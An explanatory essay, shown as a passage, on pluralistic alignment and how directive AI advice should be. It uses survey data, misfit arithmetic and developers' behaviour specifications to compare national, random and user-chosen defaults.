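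That is the right behaviour for predicting survey results, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but they say such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. An advice chatbot that behaved this way would give the woman an answer picked by a weighted random draw.

The same thing happens if a developer matches the spread of preferences about style. Suppose a share p of users want a recommendation, and the model gives one at random in a share p of conversations. Some users want a recommendation and don't get it, and others get one they didn't want:

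$$\text{misfit} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If 70% of users want a recommendation and the model gives one to a random 70% of users, 42% of all users get the wrong style. If it always recommended, only 30% would. Matching the distribution of preferences this way is never better than giving everyone the majority's style, and it is worse unless users are unanimous or evenly split.

### Whose preferences count

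Each form of pluralism also needs a group of people to measure the model against. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of group: a general population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as women over 60. They reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found that only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination.

| Form of pluralism | General population | Country or region | Subgroup |
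| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The review found no eligible work on whether models cover the range of reasonable views within a particular country. This gap matters for advice because views on arranged marriage that many Indians consider reasonable might fall outside a range drawn from a general population.

Matching a country's average can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of two equally large groups, which is easy to adapt to directiveness. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people want recommendations, but the model gives them to 20% of older people and 80% of younger ones. It recommends in half of all conversations, exactly the share of the population that wants it to. Yet if it chooses at random within each group, the share of people with the wrong style is

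$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

Smaller groups would help only if developers had enough data on them. The 20-country survey on fear of AI used national samples of 500 people. Splitting one of those samples by two genders, four age groups and five religions would leave an average of 12 or 13 people per group. If half of one such group wanted recommendations, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake noise for a difference between religions.

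Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individuals as a separate problem, because predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. For directiveness, though, the individual's preference is usually what matters. It is also easier to find out than a subgroup's, because the model can ask the user during the conversation.

### What people ask for in their own words

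In most surveys, people react to statements that researchers wrote. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote their own answers, two to five sentences on how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that truthfulness came up in 49% of them. Every other value came up in less than a quarter, including friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

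Even people who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted to hear from all sides and form their own opinion, which resembles an Overton answer. Others wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted truths they thought were unpopular. A developer who trained a model to be "truthful" would have to choose among these meanings of truth, or let users choose.

Only 5% asked for obedience. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researcher who coded the answers had already seen a language model's coding and noticed that this made her more alert to obedience. Autonomy hardly came up, with one person in favour and three against. Since the question was about how an AI should behave, those three may just not have wanted an AI with a will of its own.

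Users' own autonomy comes under a different heading, objections to AI influencing users, which appeared in 18% of answers. Some people wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", but others were worried about political or commercial bias, so the figure isn't a count of people who want a deferential model. People also wrote down whatever came to mind, and someone who takes it for granted that a chatbot does what she asks has little reason to mention obedience.

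Many requests came with conditions. One person wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others separated professional help from storytelling. Developers often train models on choices between two answers, which don't record such conditions. Suppose a rater prefers a single suggestion when asking what to cook and a comparison when asking whether to move house. If training averages her choices into one general preference, it loses that distinction. A default that users can override would preserve it.

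Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Twelve replies contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to base accuracy standards on popularity, since people who sincerely want the truth can still reward a confident mistake they don't recognise.

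The survey is much weaker evidence about differences between countries. Its African participants came from one country, and all participants wrote in English. In exploratory analyses, people from Nordic countries were 19 percentage points more likely than others to ask for customisation, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers did not test whether requests for obedience varied by region.

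### What Germans and Americans look for

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an online survey from March 2024. In it, 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States rated, from 1 to 7, how important four features were when they chose an AI service.

| Feature | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistently accurate and reliable | 5.14 | 6.02 |
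| Prevents illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Reduces bias | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Encourages positive social values | 4.43 | 4.55 |

Of these features, encouraging positive social values comes closest to directiveness, because a model that does this tries to influence its users. It was the least important feature in both countries, and the difference between the countries disappeared after Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accounted for age, gender, politics and other characteristics. The feature's low importance fits the objections to influence in the PRISM answers.

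Americans rated accuracy much higher than Germans did. A general American tendency to choose high numbers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Germans gave higher ratings on separate questions about free speech. But the two samples came from different survey companies, and Americans reported using AI more. Germans who used AI more also cared more about all four features, so the gap may shrink as AI use spreads.

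Even for accuracy, nationality explains little. Each country's average is 0.44 points from the midpoint between them, which gives a variance between countries of about 0.19. The variance among people in the same country averages about 2.2. The share due to country is therefore

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 2.2} \approx 8\%$$

The share is about 1% for safety. Accuracy and safety are also among the features developers have the least reason to adapt to a country, since both populations want them.

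### Choosing a default for two countries

Some users will never change the settings, so the default still matters. No survey shows what share of people in each country want a directive model. Willingness to accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor can serve as a rough substitute, though a person may accept a diagnosis and still want to compare treatments. In the 35-country survey, willingness ranged from 25.6% in the least willing country to 71.3% in the most willing. The table gives the share of users who would get the wrong style if these two countries had equal numbers of users and these percentages were the shares who want a directive model.

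| Policy | Less willing country | More willing country | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-directive default everywhere | 25.6% | 71.3% | 48% |
| Random style, matched to each country | 38.1% | 40.9% | 40% |
| Default set by each national majority | 25.6% | 28.7% | 27% |
| Ask everyone, with a non-directive default for the 30% who don't answer | 7.7% | 21.4% | 15% |

National defaults look much better than a single one, at 27% against 48%. But the table treats both kinds of misfit as equally bad. In the more willing country, a directive default gives unwanted direction to 28.7% of users, while a non-directive one withholds wanted direction from 71.3%. If unwanted direction is h times as bad as missing direction, the directive default is better only when

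$$28.7 \times h < 71.3 \quad\text{so}\quad h < 2.5$$

h may be close to 1 for a restaurant recommendation, since a bad dinner is soon forgotten, but it could be far above 2.5 for a decision about surgery or divorce, partly because users find too much direction harder to correct than too little. A developer would therefore do better to vary the default by topic than by country.

The example also overstates the benefit of national defaults, because it uses the two most extreme countries out of 35. Average willingness was 45.3%, and countries typically differed from it by 12 points. In two countries at that distance, with willingness of 33.3% and 57.3%, national defaults would not suit 38% of users, and a single non-directive default would not suit 45%. In the more willing country, a directive default would be better only if unwanted direction were less than 1.3 times as bad as a lack of wanted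 direction. If response styles or online samples exaggerated the differences between countries, the real advantage of national defaults would be even smaller.

Asking users does better than either policy. The last row of the table assumes that 70% answer, that they know what they want, and that those who don't answer have similar preferences. In the example with the extreme countries, asking would beat national defaults if more than 44% of users answered, and nobody would get direction they hadn't asked for. Answers will be less reliable in practice, because one person may want a verdict on a laptop and a discussion about her marriage. The model should therefore also make it easy to change style during a conversation.

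### Choosing a style and having one inferred

Kirk and colleagues have proposed "personalisation within bounds", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as letting people adjust a model to their liking unless this violates certain community values or rules. Such bounds could include fixed rules on how much confidence a model expresses, what it discloses and who makes the final decision. The proposal does not specify which community sets the bounds. If a national majority does, a minority could lose the choices that personalisation was meant to give it.

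Much personalisation relies on information about the user rather than a setting the user has chosen. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effects of this kind of personalisation on 992 people, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had a summary of a long personal questionnaire for one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and no personal information for the third.

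Participants noticed the personalisation, but it mostly made little difference. It didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or regret sharing information. In a test of overreliance, where the chatbot suggested new uses for a household item, personalisation didn't lead them to accept more of its impossible suggestions.

On the first day, people with personalised chatbots reported being less willing to follow the advice than the third group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may have caused the difference. They also suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive, but the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. By the fifth day, the gap for the questionnaire group had roughly halved.

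Willingness to follow the advice rose in all three groups. After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. A company that surveyed its regular users to choose a default would therefore partly measure the effect of its own product.

Nobody in the study chose how directive the chatbot should be, so the study is weak evidence about a setting that users control. A 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues also summarise, is slightly more relevant. In that study, people preferred models fine-tuned on data about users' preferences to both unpersonalised models and models that only had information about the user in their instructions. Part of that advantage may come from the training method, but the result fits the idea that people's choices are a better guide than their personal details.

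### What developers' rules say

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values behind the new version, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out something the user could regret, such as sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

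The Spec also draws a similar distinction between "by default" and "if requested". According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override some of its principles, while context alone can override its weaker guidelines. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that users may ask a model to take a particular viewpoint, but that the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they would like it. Applied to directiveness, that rule would count against giving Indian users a directive model on the grounds that other Indians accept AI doctors. The same report says that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the new Spec.

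Local norms are harder to accommodate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions new defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. These defaults could conflict when a woman asks about an operation in a place where families usually decide together. The model could avoid the conflict by asking whether she wants to involve her family.

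Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, in contrast to the Spec's principles and rules of action. A model that relies on character might handle the woman's question more sensitively than one with a rule about families, but outsiders would find it harder to predict what it would do in Jordan or Sweden.

An earlier set of Anthropic's principles, from 2023, addressed cultural differences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an instruction to prefer whichever response would seem least harmful or offensive to people outside the West. The instruction treats most of the world as a single audience. It also covers only harm and offence, so a model could follow it and still be far too directive for some of those people. The only attempt Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found to involve the public in writing such principles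 was limited to American citizens.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and lower on political and sexual content.

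The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The reasoning model had earlier training on human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagreed, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting different values. If OpenAI does define several, letting users choose among them would fit the evidence better than assigning them by country.

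Participants in the exercise also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), according to a follow-up by OpenAI. These ratings could help to choose a default for directiveness because, unlike yes-or-no answers, they record how much people care. Suppose researchers asked about the criterion "recommends one option" in the country where 71.3% want a directive model. If that majority rated it 3 on average and everyone else rated it −8, unwanted direction would be about 2.7 times as bad as missing direction. That exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so the non-directive default would be slightly better even there.
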